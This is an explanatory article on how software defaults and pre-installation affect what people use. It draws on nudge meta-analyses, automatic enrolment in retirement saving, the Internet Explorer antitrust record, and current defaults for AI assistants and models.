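# Default settings and pre-installed software: do default AI models change what people use?

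## What a default is and how its effect is measured

A default is the option that applies if the user does nothing. Almost all software has defaults. A new phone opens web links in a particular browser, the browser sends searches to a particular search engine, and a chatbot answers with a particular AI model until someone picks another. Companies pay heavily to be the default. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) puts Google's 2021 payments to Apple for making it the default search engine on Apple's products at about $20 billion.

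Payments on that scale suggest that defaults change what people use. But a device maker may also pick as its default the product that most of its customers would have chosen anyway, in which case the default didn't make the product popular. Measuring a default's effect requires separating these two possibilities, which is harder because people use the word "default" for several different arrangements.

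### Pre-installed, default, prominent, or the only option

Pre-installed software is already on a device when someone buys it. A default is the program that the operating system opens without asking, such as the browser that opens when a user taps a link in an email. An Android phone may come with both Google's Chrome and Samsung's browser, but only one of them can be the default.

An app's placement is also separate from whether it is pre-installed. In *The role of choice architecture on competition* (2024), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pays particular attention to the "hotseat", the row of apps at the bottom of a phone's home screen that stays visible as the user moves between screens. Chrome was in that row on the Google and Motorola phones the regulator looked at. On a Samsung S20, Chrome was also pre-installed, but it was inside a folder and much less visible.

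Some defaults are locked, meaning the user cannot change them. Safari has been the only browser pre-installed on iPhones since 2007, according to the CMA's *Pre-installation, default settings and choice architecture for mobile browsers*, and Apple has let owners change the default browser only since September 2020. Before then, an owner could download another browser and open it by hand, but links still opened in Safari. Because nobody could change the setting in 2015, the fact that nobody did is not evidence of how strongly people stick with defaults. A current AI case looks similar. Euronews (2026) reports that the European Commission is investigating Meta for building its AI into WhatsApp with no way to opt out or choose another chatbot.

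Pre-installation, prominent placement and default status tend to occur together. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* describes Safari on iPhones and Chrome on Android as pre-installed, prominently placed on many new phones and often the default as well. Contracts can also make pre-installation exclusive. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018) found that Google had paid some manufacturers and network operators on condition that Google Search was the only search app they pre-installed. When these arrangements are combined, a product's success doesn't show how much the default setting contributed.

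A designer can also preselect nothing and require the user to pick before going on, which is called active choice. A choice screen does this for rival products, often because a regulator requires it. The phone or browser shows several browsers or search engines, and the user must select one. The European Parliament (2026) says that under the EU's Digital Markets Act, these screens appear both during device set-up and in the system settings. An ordinary default also leaves users free to choose, but doesn't require them to. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Google Dominates the Search Engine Market*, Leon Musolff, an economist who studies search engines, says people "technically" have the choice but never face an active one.

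### Three layers of default in AI products

An AI product can have a default assistant, a default model and default settings. Evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The assistant is whatever a device or app offers when someone asks it for help. In iOS 27, Apple's 2026 phone software, the Siri app opens with Apple's own Siri AI. A user who wants ChatGPT can hold a finger on the text field, tap "Ask…" and select it, according to Mendes (2026) in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, written before the software's release. On Android, rival assistants get only restricted access to key functions of the phone, while Google's own AI services have full access, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission has ordered changes that will start to benefit users in July 2027.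 Until then, an Android owner who stays with Google's Gemini may be doing so because rival assistants can do less on that phone, not because they neglected to change a setting.

The model is the AI system that produces the answer inside the product. ChatGPT users have already chosen an assistant, but OpenAI still chooses which model they start with. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for people on the Free and Go plans. By late November, the default in ChatGPT was GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Some products use a model router, software that selects an AI model for each request. The default is then a rule for assigning models, and there may be no single default model.

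An assistant and the model it uses can come from different companies. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) described code in Apple's software that allows Anthropic's Claude to appear as an extension of Siri, as ChatGPT already does. Someone using such an extension would still have Siri as the assistant, but another company's model would write the reply.

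Settings control how the product behaves, such as whether a content filter is on or whether the company may train on a user's conversations. *Influencing Software Usage*, a 1998 paper, lists the options a designer has for a feature that needs configuring: ship it with settings already chosen, ship it switched off, or make users configure it before the software will run (active choice).

Other design features besides default status can also lead people to keep a setting. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) counts an option as a default if it is selected before the user does anything, and its first experiment tested preselection separately from visual emphasis and from obstruction. The same separation matters for AI, because if a company turns a protection on and also puts the switch four menus deep, the number of people who leave it on reflects both decisions.

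A single default sometimes determines both the model and a setting. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) told some paying users that a default preset might now give them GPT-6.1 Terra at "Medium" instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at "Light".

### The default effect

The default effect is the share of people using an option when it is the default, minus the share using it when another option is. For two products, A and B:

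default effect = (share using A when A is the default) − (share using A when B is the default)

Suppose 60 per cent of people use A when A is the default, and 45 per cent still use A when B is the default. The effect of the default is the difference, 15 percentage points, because most of the people who use A when it is the default would have used it anyway. If everyone uses exactly one of the two products, measuring B's share gives the same effect, since it rises from 40 per cent when A is the default to 55 per cent when B is.

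If nobody avoids a product because it is the default, these numbers also imply that roughly 45 per cent of people use A either way, 40 per cent use B either way, and 15 per cent use whichever is preset. So a quarter of A's users in the first situation use it because it is the default. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results and found two in which preselecting an option significantly reduced its uptake.

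The 60 per cent figure is compatible with an effect of zero, if 60 per cent would also use A with B as the default, and with an effect of 60 points, if nobody would. A high share for a pre-installed product is therefore weak evidence that the default changed what people use, unless we also know what share the product would have had among the same people with something else preset.

Comparing devices with different defaults can overstate a default's effect. The European Commission reported that in 2016 people made more than 95 per cent of searches on Android devices through Google, which came pre-installed. On Windows Mobile phones, where Microsoft's Bing came pre-installed, Google's share was under 25 per cent. Pre-installation probably explains at least some of this gap of more than 70 points, but these were different people who had bought different phones. People who chose a Microsoft phone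 may well have liked Microsoft's other products more than the average Android buyer did, and the gap includes any effect of that preference.

A default's effect can also be misstated by confusing percentage points with percent. In the example above, making A the default raises its share from 45% to 60%, which is an increase of 15 percentage points, or one third. Jachimowicz and colleagues put the average effect in two-option studies at about 27 percentage points. A Columbia Business School summary reported that people chose the preselected option "27 percent more often", which describes a relative increase instead.

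The measured effect of a default also depends on what it is compared with. The CMA cited the same figure as a comparison with having no default, whereas the review compared opt-out with opt-in designs and excluded comparisons with forced choice. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts an experiment on organ donation that shows the difference this can make. When donation was the default, 82 per cent of participants chose to donate, compared with 42 per cent when non-donation was the default, so the default effect was 40 points. Under active choice, where participants had to decide, the figure was 79 per cent. Nearly all of the effect came from the default against donating, which lowered donation by 37 points relative to active choice, while the default in favour raised it by only 3. In Hovenkamp's model of search engines, by contrast, a choice screen produces a result exactly midway between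 those of the two defaults, before the companies adjust their advertising. The midpoint in the donation experiment would have been 62 per cent.

The gap between the two comparisons may be even wider for search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment to estimate a model of the American desktop market, then simulated changes to it. In the simulations, choice screens in Chrome raised Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points, while making Bing the default in every browser raised it by 39. How much Google's default position is worth therefore depends on what would replace it.

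### Accepting, keeping and using

A person can accept a default at set-up and change it a week later, or keep it for years but rarely use the product. Persistence is how long people keep a default once they are able to change it, so a single survey on the first day cannot measure it. CERRE (2023), a European research centre on regulation, similarly attributes the initial choice of a pre-installed browser or search engine to a default effect, and staying with it afterwards to a status quo effect.

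Allcott and colleagues measured both how many people accepted a new default and how many kept it. They offered one group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone. Of the Google users in this group, 81 per cent accepted. Among those who switched, Bing's share was 66 per cent after one week, 60 per cent after two and 46 per cent after two months. By then, a little over a third of the people who had received the offer were still using Bing, far fewer than the 81 per cent who had first switched. These people knew they had changed a setting and were paid to do it, so the figures may not match what happens when a company changes a default unannounced.

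Use is hard to measure. *Influencing Software Usage* cites a figure from Netscape, which made a popular browser in the 1990s, that 40 per cent of visitors to its website came because they had never changed the browser's home page. Their visits were counted, though many of them presumably went straight to another site. People may also use several competing products side by side, which is known as multihoming. Someone who leaves the preset assistant in place but does all their work in another app would count as a user of the default if use were measured by settings rather than by questions asked.

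### Kinds of evidence

A randomised experiment assigns people to different defaults by chance. With enough participants, the groups are alike in everything else, including how much they like each product, so a later difference in use is the effect of the assignment. Allcott and colleagues did this with 2,354 desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. *Competition by Design* (2026) also tests how default settings affect actual search behaviour. The participants and setting of such experiments may not be representative. Allcott's participants were survey-takers, richer and better educated than American adults in general, and the experiment did not cover phones, where switching may take more effort.

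Researchers often can't randomise who gets a default, but they can compare countries where a rule changed with countries where it didn't. Suppose a product's share falls by 5 points where a regulator imposes a choice screen and by 2 points where none does. The extra 3 points are the estimated effect of the screen, assuming the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. A rival's advertising campaign in one country would break that assumption. Hovenkamp cites work of this general kind by Decarolis and colleagues on Android choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey, where the fall in Google's share ranged from under 2 per cent to as much as 12, depending on the country and the screen. Such a study measures the effect of replacing a default with a choice, but not the effect of replacing it with a different default.

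A market-share series tracks one product's share over time. This is the easiest evidence to find, but it is the hardest to interpret because companies rarely change only one thing at a time. When OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for Free and Go users, it also promised them unlimited text chats from the following week, so a rise in Luna's use that month would have had at least two possible explanations. OpenAI is also due to retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. People who move to GPT-6.2 Sol after that date will no longer be able to stay with their old model, so counting them as following a default would overstate its effect. A series is more useful for showing that default status was not enough to keep a product's users, as when its share collapses even though it has remained the default for years.

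## How large default effects are and how long they last

Most of what researchers know about defaults comes from outside software, and the most influential studies concern retirement saving. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan funded by a share of each pay cheque and often a contribution from the employer. Employees traditionally had to sign up themselves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up new staff with a preset contribution rate and fund, and lets anyone opt out.

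Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that introduced automatic enrolment in its retirement savings plan for new hires only. At a similar point in their employment, 86 per cent of people hired after the change participated, compared with 37 per cent of those hired in the year before it, a default effect of about 49 percentage points. About three quarters of the participants hired under the new rule were still contributing the default 3 per cent of pay. Many had also kept the default fund, although few earlier hires had chosen that combination of rate and fund. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice.

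Recruits from different years may differ, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 49 points. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) avoided this problem in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* by randomly assigning employees of an Afghan mobile phone operator to a savings account that took 5 per cent of their salary unless they opted out, or to one that took nothing unless they opted in. Two months later, 68 per cent of the first group were saving, compared with 28 per cent of the second. To get the same increase with money, the employer would have had to add 50 cents for every dollar saved.

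Choosing between two contribution rates is more like choosing between two browsers than joining a plan is. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) review earlier research on an American chemical company that raised its default rate from 3 to 6 per cent for new hires. After 15 to 24 months in the job, the share contributing 3 per cent was 28 per cent under the old default and 4 per cent under the new one. The share contributing 6 per cent rose from 24 to 49 per cent. The default effect was therefore about 25 points at either rate, roughly half the effect that Madrian and Shea found for joining a plan. The share contributing more than 6 per cent fell from 41 to 30 per cent, which suggests that the higher default kept some people from contributing more.

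### The average across 58 sets of results

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 35 articles. These covered 73,675 participants, of whom 41,952 came from a single dataset. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The estimate was 0.63 when they allowed for results from the same article tending to resemble each other.

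The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This works directly for amounts, such as dollars donated. For yes-or-no choices, researchers can convert the two shares with an arcsine formula:

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share choosing the option when people must opt out of it, and p₂ is the share when they must opt in. A d of 0.68 corresponds to a rise from 33 to 67 per cent, from 5 to 29 per cent, or from 80 to 98 per cent. The last rise is only 18 points, compared with 34 for the first, because fewer people are left to persuade when most would choose the option anyway. The 27-point average for yes-or-no choices comes from 38 of the datasets.

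The average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any particular default. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, 10 showed no significant effect and 2 were significantly negative. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that only 2 per cent of the variation between results came from sampling error, meaning chance differences in who took part. Nearly all the rest reflected real differences between the studies.

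The researchers had limited success explaining those differences. Default effects were larger in consumer choices, by 0.73 on the d scale, and apparently smaller in environmental ones. They did not clearly differ between field and laboratory studies, or between choices with and without real financial consequences. The consumer result is the most relevant to software, but the researchers could only speculate about its cause. One possibility they raise is that people have weaker preferences about products.

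Two trained raters also scored each study on three possible reasons for accepting a default. Effects were larger where people probably saw the default as a recommendation (implied endorsement), and where they probably saw it as something they already had. Effects were not larger in studies that scored higher on ease, meaning that keeping the default saved more effort. However, few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out, so this result does not show that a hidden off switch makes little difference. Governments and companies do vary that difficulty. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, then began to require a notarised statement, and the meta-analysis is weak evidence about the effect of a change that large.

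### What remains after correcting for publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average across published work. The dispute over how much this matters here began with a larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021). It pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, such as defaults and reminders, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available. The overall average was d = 0.45, which the authors later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was 0.62, close to the earlier estimate. A smaller meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, found 0.58 for defaults, but from only 14 effects and with an interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

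Mertens and colleagues noticed that small studies in their collection tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged over several statistical models of this bias, and the estimated overall effect fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also reanalysed the data, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They used three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

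Neither group published a corrected figure for defaults alone. The nearest is Maier and colleagues' estimate for nudges that change how options are arranged, a category that includes defaults and other techniques, such as changing the range of options. Correction reduced the average effect in this category from a d of 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23. By the arcsine formula, a d of 0.12 would raise the share of people choosing an option from about 47 to 53 per cent. The interval runs from no effect to a rise from about 39 to 61 per cent.

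Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their scepticism, citing the 2019 meta-analysis. A test called trim and fill gives some support for this. It plots results by their precision and, if imprecise studies lean to one side, adds the results that seem to be missing from the other. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to the whole nudge collection, the average dropped to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to the default studies, it added eight results on the high side and raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. The 0.80 is doubtful, since tests of this kind are unreliable when true effects vary as much as these do. But the default studies don't show the lopsided pattern that made the wider literature look suspect.

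Critics have also attacked the corrections. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked at the studies behind the averages and found that the largest effect on food choices came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta. They think an average of such different studies means little. They also suggest that the published average could be too low, because researchers may not bother to study defaults when everyone already expects a large effect.

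Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction models assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. Few published results are negative, so the models' results imply that researchers left the backfires unpublished. The data fit another explanation equally well, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Using a method that includes only positive results, Replication Index estimated their average effect at 0.37 after correction, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. A companion post, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, adds that Maier and colleagues' method tends to pull estimates of real effects towards zero.

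Maier and colleagues softened their claim in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They would now put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, and they estimate that about a fifth of the nudges in academic studies have effects above 0.3 even after correction. Both sides therefore accept that some nudges work well, and defaults are probably among them.

DellaVigna and Linos had the complete record of trials, so their comparison didn't need a statistical correction. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, they found that nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while 126 trials by two government-linked "nudge units" raised it by 1.4. Selective publication and small samples explained most of the gap. Their main comparison left out trials of defaults, so it can't show how much to reduce the 27 points,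 but it is a reason to expect a new default to have a smaller effect than the published average.

Selective publication is less of a problem for the retirement studies, which use payroll and plan records covering whole groups of new employees. It also can't easily produce gaps of 40 or 50 points at one employer after another. Selective publication could have inflated the average across all settings, but nobody has established by how much.

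### How quickly the gap closes

Two groups given different defaults can become more alike over time because people leave the default, or because people who started without it choose the same option on their own. In retirement plans, the second accounts for most of the change in participation. The figures below, from the review by Beshears and colleagues, cover everyone who had ever joined the plan at the two companies, but only current contributors among the US Army's civilian staff.

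| Employer | Time in the job | Had to opt in | Automatically enrolled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office equipment company | 6 months | 26% | 93% | 67 points |
| | 12 months | 38% | 96% | 58 points |
| | 36 months | 65% | 99% | 34 points |
| Chemical company | 3 months | 59% | 94% | 35 points |
| | 12 months | 70% | 96% | 26 points |
| | 24 months | 75% | 97% | 22 points |
| US Army civilians | 1–6 months | 45% | 91% | 46 points |
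| | 7–12 months | 62% | 96% | 34 points |
| | 49–53 months | 76% | 94% | 18 points |

Automatically enrolled employees rarely left, but the default effect still fell by half or more at two of the three employers because many employees who weren't automatically enrolled later joined on their own. Automatic enrollment would only have made these employees join sooner. A default effect can therefore shrink even when most people stay with the default, and a study that follows only people who received the default will miss this.

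The Army's automatically enrolled staff also moved away from the default contribution rate of 3 per cent. After 7 to 12 months, 41 per cent were contributing at that rate, compared with 27 per cent after about four years. Only 5 per cent of earlier hires chose 3 per cent at either point, so the default's effect on the share contributing at that rate fell from 36 percentage points to 22.

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found the same fading in more than 100 American plans and a representative British survey. Automatic enrolment clearly raised saving at 12 months, but by 36 months the average gain was modest. Using a model of how people save over a lifetime, he estimated that a switching cost of about $250 would explain their inertia, whereas earlier studies had needed thousands of dollars. His estimate is lower because people who fail to join this year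 can make up for it by saving more next year. They lose little by waiting, so even a small obstacle is enough to explain the delay. In an earlier version of the work, the model predicted that automatic enrolment would have a negligible long-term effect on wealth except among the lowest earners.

Some of the money also leaves the plan. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine companies introduced automatic policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. The companies had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises the contribution rate each year unless the employee opts out), or both. Earlier researchers' method, which uses contributions in the first year of employment and assumes that 85 per cent of people accept escalation, gives an increase in saving of 2.6 per cent of income. Choi and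 colleagues instead estimated how much each person still had saved after leaving the job and converted it into a yearly savings rate. This gave an increase of 0.6 per cent of income, which is 77 per cent smaller.

Part of that reduction came from employees without the automatic policies, who raised their contributions over time. Job changes also contributed. At plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, 29 per cent of new employees had left within a year and 52 per cent within three. Many people leave before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42 per cent of the money in their accounts. Reuter, a finance researcher who reviewed this literature, notes that people also financed some of their extra saving with debt.

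Employees accepted default contribution increases much less often than earlier work had suggested. In a wider sample of 21 companies, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third. The older figure of 85 per cent was mostly a count of people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, and did not show whether their contributions then went up. Acceptance was higher in Vanguard's plans, at around 60 per cent, and nine companies are a small sample. But using Vanguard's rates raised the estimated gain at companies with escalation by only 0.4 per cent of income, so the overall gain would still be well below 2.6 per cent.

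Some of these losses, such as withdrawals, have no counterpart in software, because people can't withdraw their past use of a browser. The savings figures measure a default's eventual effect, which can be smaller than intended even when most people leave the setting alone.

### When people reject a default

People quickly abandon a default that is too burdensome. Beshears and colleagues studied a British company that enrolled new staff at a default contribution rate of 12 per cent of pay, far above the 1 to 6 per cent examined in earlier research. The rate was also bad for most employees because the company matched only contributions above 12 per cent. After a year, 25 per cent of employees were still at the default. In comparable studies of plans with a 3 per cent default, the share ranged from 33 to 71 per cent.

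The same employees were much less likely to leave the default investment fund. Two thirds kept it for the whole year, including many who had changed their contribution rate. Those who changed their rate had evidently dealt with the form, so general passivity can't explain why they kept the fund. Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea of how much they wanted to save but little idea of how to invest it, so they relied on the company's choice. The fund may also have suited most of them. The company had no earlier group of staff without automatic enrolment to compare them with, so the study measures how long employees kept the defaults, but not how much the defaults changed their choices.

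People may stay with a default that doesn't suit them, so data on who stays can't by itself settle which default would be best for users. Employees who stayed at a default contribution rate of 12 per cent earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have predicted. Yet among those who opted out, the lower-paid moved further from 12 per cent than the higher-paid, which suggests that the default suited the lower-paid less. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low earners face higher barriers to making an active decision.

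Existing preferences seem to matter for nudges more generally. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review article, cites evidence that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether anyone discloses the nudge. However, *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers can't yet reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

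Software shares several of the conditions under which defaults tend to last. Many users have weak preferences between search engines or AI models they have never compared, much like an employee looking at a list of funds. The stakes are usually low too, which makes it easier for the effort of switching to outweigh the benefit, though defaults can have strong effects even on retirement saving, where the sums are large. If an obstacle worth $250 can keep people at the wrong savings rate for a year or more, a few minutes in a settings menu may be enough to keep them with a slightly worse browser. Some software defaults are also hard to change, a condition that the experiments in the meta-analysis barely tested.

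Frequent use, however, should shorten the life of a default whose faults are obvious. A person may look at a pension statement once a year but uses a browser or chatbot every day, and so has many more chances to notice that it is slow or wrong. Frequent use should have less effect when the faults are hard to see, as with a setting that shares data in the background. Replacing a device can also undo a user's change to a default. Employees who move between companies that raise pension contributions automatically go back to the lowest rate, and someone who buys a new phone may likewise find the manufacturer's choices in place again.

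## Pre-installed browsers: Internet Explorer and Safari

Browsers have the longest record of any software default, and people cite it to argue both that defaults are powerful and that they are weak. Microsoft began shipping Internet Explorer with Windows in 1995, and by 1999 it had about three quarters of all browser use. Over the next fifteen years it lost most of that share, even though Microsoft still shipped it with Windows. Apple's Safari has kept the great majority of browsing on iPhones since 2007, but Apple set rules for iPhone browsers that Microsoft never imposed on Windows.

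### Internet Explorer against Netscape

When Microsoft entered the market, most people browsed with Netscape Navigator. *The rise of Chrome* (Tamary and Feitelson, 2015) dates Navigator's release to December 1994 and puts its share at around 80 per cent less than two years later. Most of the evidence on what happened next comes from *United States v. Microsoft*, the antitrust case in which the American government accused Microsoft of illegally shutting Netscape out. In his 1999 findings of fact, the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Microsoft included Internet Explorer in the first version of Windows 95 it licensed to computer makers, in July 1995, and did not let them remove it (US Department of Justice, 2006).

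Pre-installation had little effect at first. In January 1996 Internet Explorer had around 5 per cent of browser use and Navigator more than 80, according to Microsoft estimates that Jackson accepted. Many people still had older computers, which explains some of the gap, but the early versions of Internet Explorer were also poor. In the findings it proposed to the court, the US Department of Justice argued that the first two versions won few users because Navigator was much better. Cameron Myhrvold, a Microsoft executive, agreed in his testimony that distribution was "necessary but insufficient".

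Microsoft closed most of the quality gap with Internet Explorer 3, in August 1996. By November 1997 Internet Explorer had 36 per cent of use and Navigator had 55 per cent, and by August 1998 the two were level. Much of the change came from people new to the web. Of those who started browsing in the second half of 1997, 57 per cent used Internet Explorer, well above its share among all browser users.

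Existing users were harder to move. Fisher, the government's economic expert, quotes in *Testimony Of Franklin M. Fisher* a Microsoft email of March 1997 reporting that 80 per cent of people who didn't use Internet Explorer had no plans to switch to it. So inertia protected Navigator while pre-installation helped Internet Explorer. Bresnahan and Yin (2004), in *Standard Setting in Markets*, say Microsoft overtook Netscape because of rapid growth in demand as well as the distribution system. In a market with few new users, the same default would probably have worked more slowly.

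### The comparison between internet providers

In the 1990s, people usually reached the internet through access providers such as AOL, which often supplied a browser with their connection software. Only some providers had agreed to favour Internet Explorer, so the court could compare their subscribers with those of other providers. It used data from AdKnowledge, a company that delivered advertisements to websites. On one day each month, AdKnowledge recorded which browser displayed each advertisement and, where it could, which provider the reader used. The table shows Internet Explorer's share of use.

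| Subscribers to | January 1997 | August 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions on rival browsers | about 20% | about 30% | 10 points |
| All providers | 22% | 49% | 27 points |
| AOL and CompuServe | 22% | 87% | 65 points |

Economists often round these figures. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* (Chen and Schwartz, 2025) gives them as a rise from 20 to 90 per cent at providers that made Internet Explorer the default, and from 20 to 30 per cent at the others. It takes the comparison from *The Determination of Antitrust Liability in United States v. Microsoft* (Dunham, 2006), which describes the court's reliance on the government's empirical evidence as unusual.

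If Internet Explorer would otherwise have gained 10 points at AOL and CompuServe too, the arrangements there added 55 points. This comparison is more informative than the browser's overall rise because it helps rule out two of the usual rival explanations, price and quality. Internet Explorer was free everywhere and improved for everyone at the same time, so neither can easily explain why it did so much better at some providers than at others.

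But the 55 points reflect much more than the effect of a default. AOL built its software around Internet Explorer, so a subscriber who wanted Navigator had to find it, download it and run it separately. According to the US Department of Justice, the contract also barred AOL from telling subscribers on screen that they could download Navigator, or telling them which words to type into its search function to find it. Other providers had to include Internet Explorer as the only browser in at least 75 per cent of the software they shipped, and could supply a rival only to customers who asked for it. Fisher cites MCI, a telephone company with such a contract, which could not tell customers that other browsers were available.

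Downloading was also slow. The government's expert tried it three times, and each download took between 30 and 60 minutes, not counting installation. According to a 1997 Microsoft email, only 30 per cent of internet users had ever downloaded a new browser. Chen and Schwartz note that changing browsers then was harder than changing search engines is now, so the result probably overstates the effect of a default where an alternative is a few taps away.

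The subscribers may also have differed, since AOL attracted many beginners, who were presumably more likely than other people to use whatever came with the service. AOL had also used its own browser before the deal with Microsoft, and its subscribers only began moving to software based on Internet Explorer in November 1996. Some of the later rise may therefore have come from people updating their AOL software rather than switching from Navigator.

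A Microsoft study, which Jackson also cites, covers a wider group of providers. At the end of 1997, Internet Explorer had over 60 per cent of use among subscribers to providers that had made it their default and less than 20 per cent among subscribers to the rest, still a gap of more than 40 points. Internet Explorer made up 94 per cent of the browsers shipped by the first group and 14 per cent of those shipped by the second, so a fair number of the first group's subscribers were using a different browser from the one their provider was then shipping. Contracts restricted many of these providers too, and Microsoft hadn't chosen them at random, so the 40-point gap is probably an upper limit on the effect of the default.

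AOL's executives expected nearly all of its subscribers to switch browsers if the default changed. In November 1998, when AOL was about to buy Netscape, they told their board that replacing Internet Explorer with Netscape's browser would shift the market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favour. AOL's subscribers made up a little over a third of Internet Explorer's users, or roughly 17 per cent of the whole market, so a 15-point shift would have required almost all of them to switch. The prediction was never tested, because AOL kept Internet Explorer. It did so partly because Microsoft would otherwise have removed AOL from the Windows desktop, where its placement had brought it about 970,000 new subscribers in a year.

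Some employees had no choice of browser. Redmond Channel Partner's *Zona Research* (1999) reports a survey of 236 companies in which 73 per cent had a policy on browsers, and 69 per cent of those with a policy required Internet Explorer. About half of the companies therefore required it. Their employees who used Internet Explorer were following an instruction, even if the browser had come with the computer.

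Jackson attributed Internet Explorer's rise to a combination of causes. He thought it might never have overtaken Navigator if Microsoft had not improved it, and that giving it away with Windows had certainly helped. But its share began to climb steeply months before version 4, the first to beat Navigator in many reviews, so he ruled out superior quality as the explanation. He also doubted that including it with Windows would have been enough without the restrictions on computer makers and internet providers. Microsoft's economist disputed part of this account, citing a survey in which Navigator's share held steady during 1997 while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

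The restrictions on computer makers left Netscape with few ways to ship its browser on new PCs. By January 1998 Microsoft counted 60 such opportunities, made up of 15 manufacturers each selling to four kinds of customer, and Netscape had only four of them. But Microsoft's figures from late 1997 suggest that most people got their browser elsewhere. Only 20 per cent of users had received theirs with a computer, 25 per cent had received it from an internet provider, and more than half had got it some other way, such as by downloading it or from an employer.

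### New computers and new versions

In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices* (2005), Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin tried to separate the effect of distribution from the effect of quality. They analyzed how quickly people took up new versions of a browser and how people divided between Internet Explorer and Navigator. In both analyses, distribution with new computers had a larger effect than technical improvement.

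If people choose browsers mainly for quality, they should quickly adopt a much better version even when they have to download it. If they mainly use what comes with their computer, the new version should spread only as fast as people buy new machines. The researchers could also observe similar software both when it came with new computers and when it didn't, because distribution arrangements changed during the 1990s. The latest Navigator came with new Windows computers only at some times, and the same was true of Internet Explorer on Macs.

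A later paper by the same researchers and a colleague uses a variation on their regressions, which has roughly this form:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = v + b × t + c × d

Here s is the share of a brand's users who have its newest version, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a user has it. The term v is a separate number for each version's attractiveness, t is the time since the version's release, and d stands for measures of how the browser was distributed, such as with new computers. The sizes of the estimated terms show how much of a version's success came from its merits and how much from distribution.

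Bresnahan presented the work at a conference in 2004. The Chicago Fed's *The Economics of Standards* (2004) records his view that people were "rationally ignorant" about browsers, meaning that learning about alternatives wasn't worth their time. Market shares alone can't establish that motive. *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice* (Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin, 2011) tests the claim with surveys of web users that the Georgia Institute of Technology ran online between 1995 and 1998. The surveys asked people whether they had the newest version of their browser, and the university's server recorded which version they had.

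The researchers studied 5,556 Internet Explorer users on Windows. Only 40 per cent had the newest version, and 44 per cent of those asked either didn't know whether they had it or answered wrongly. People whose computers certainly came with the newest version were about 71 percentage points more likely to be using it than people whose computers could not have come with it. The researchers then modelled learning about a new version separately from deciding to install it. In a typical month, only about one in seven people who hadn't heard of the newest version found out about it. Once they did, their estimated probability of installing it was 96 per cent. Slow modems had some effect, but a much smaller one.

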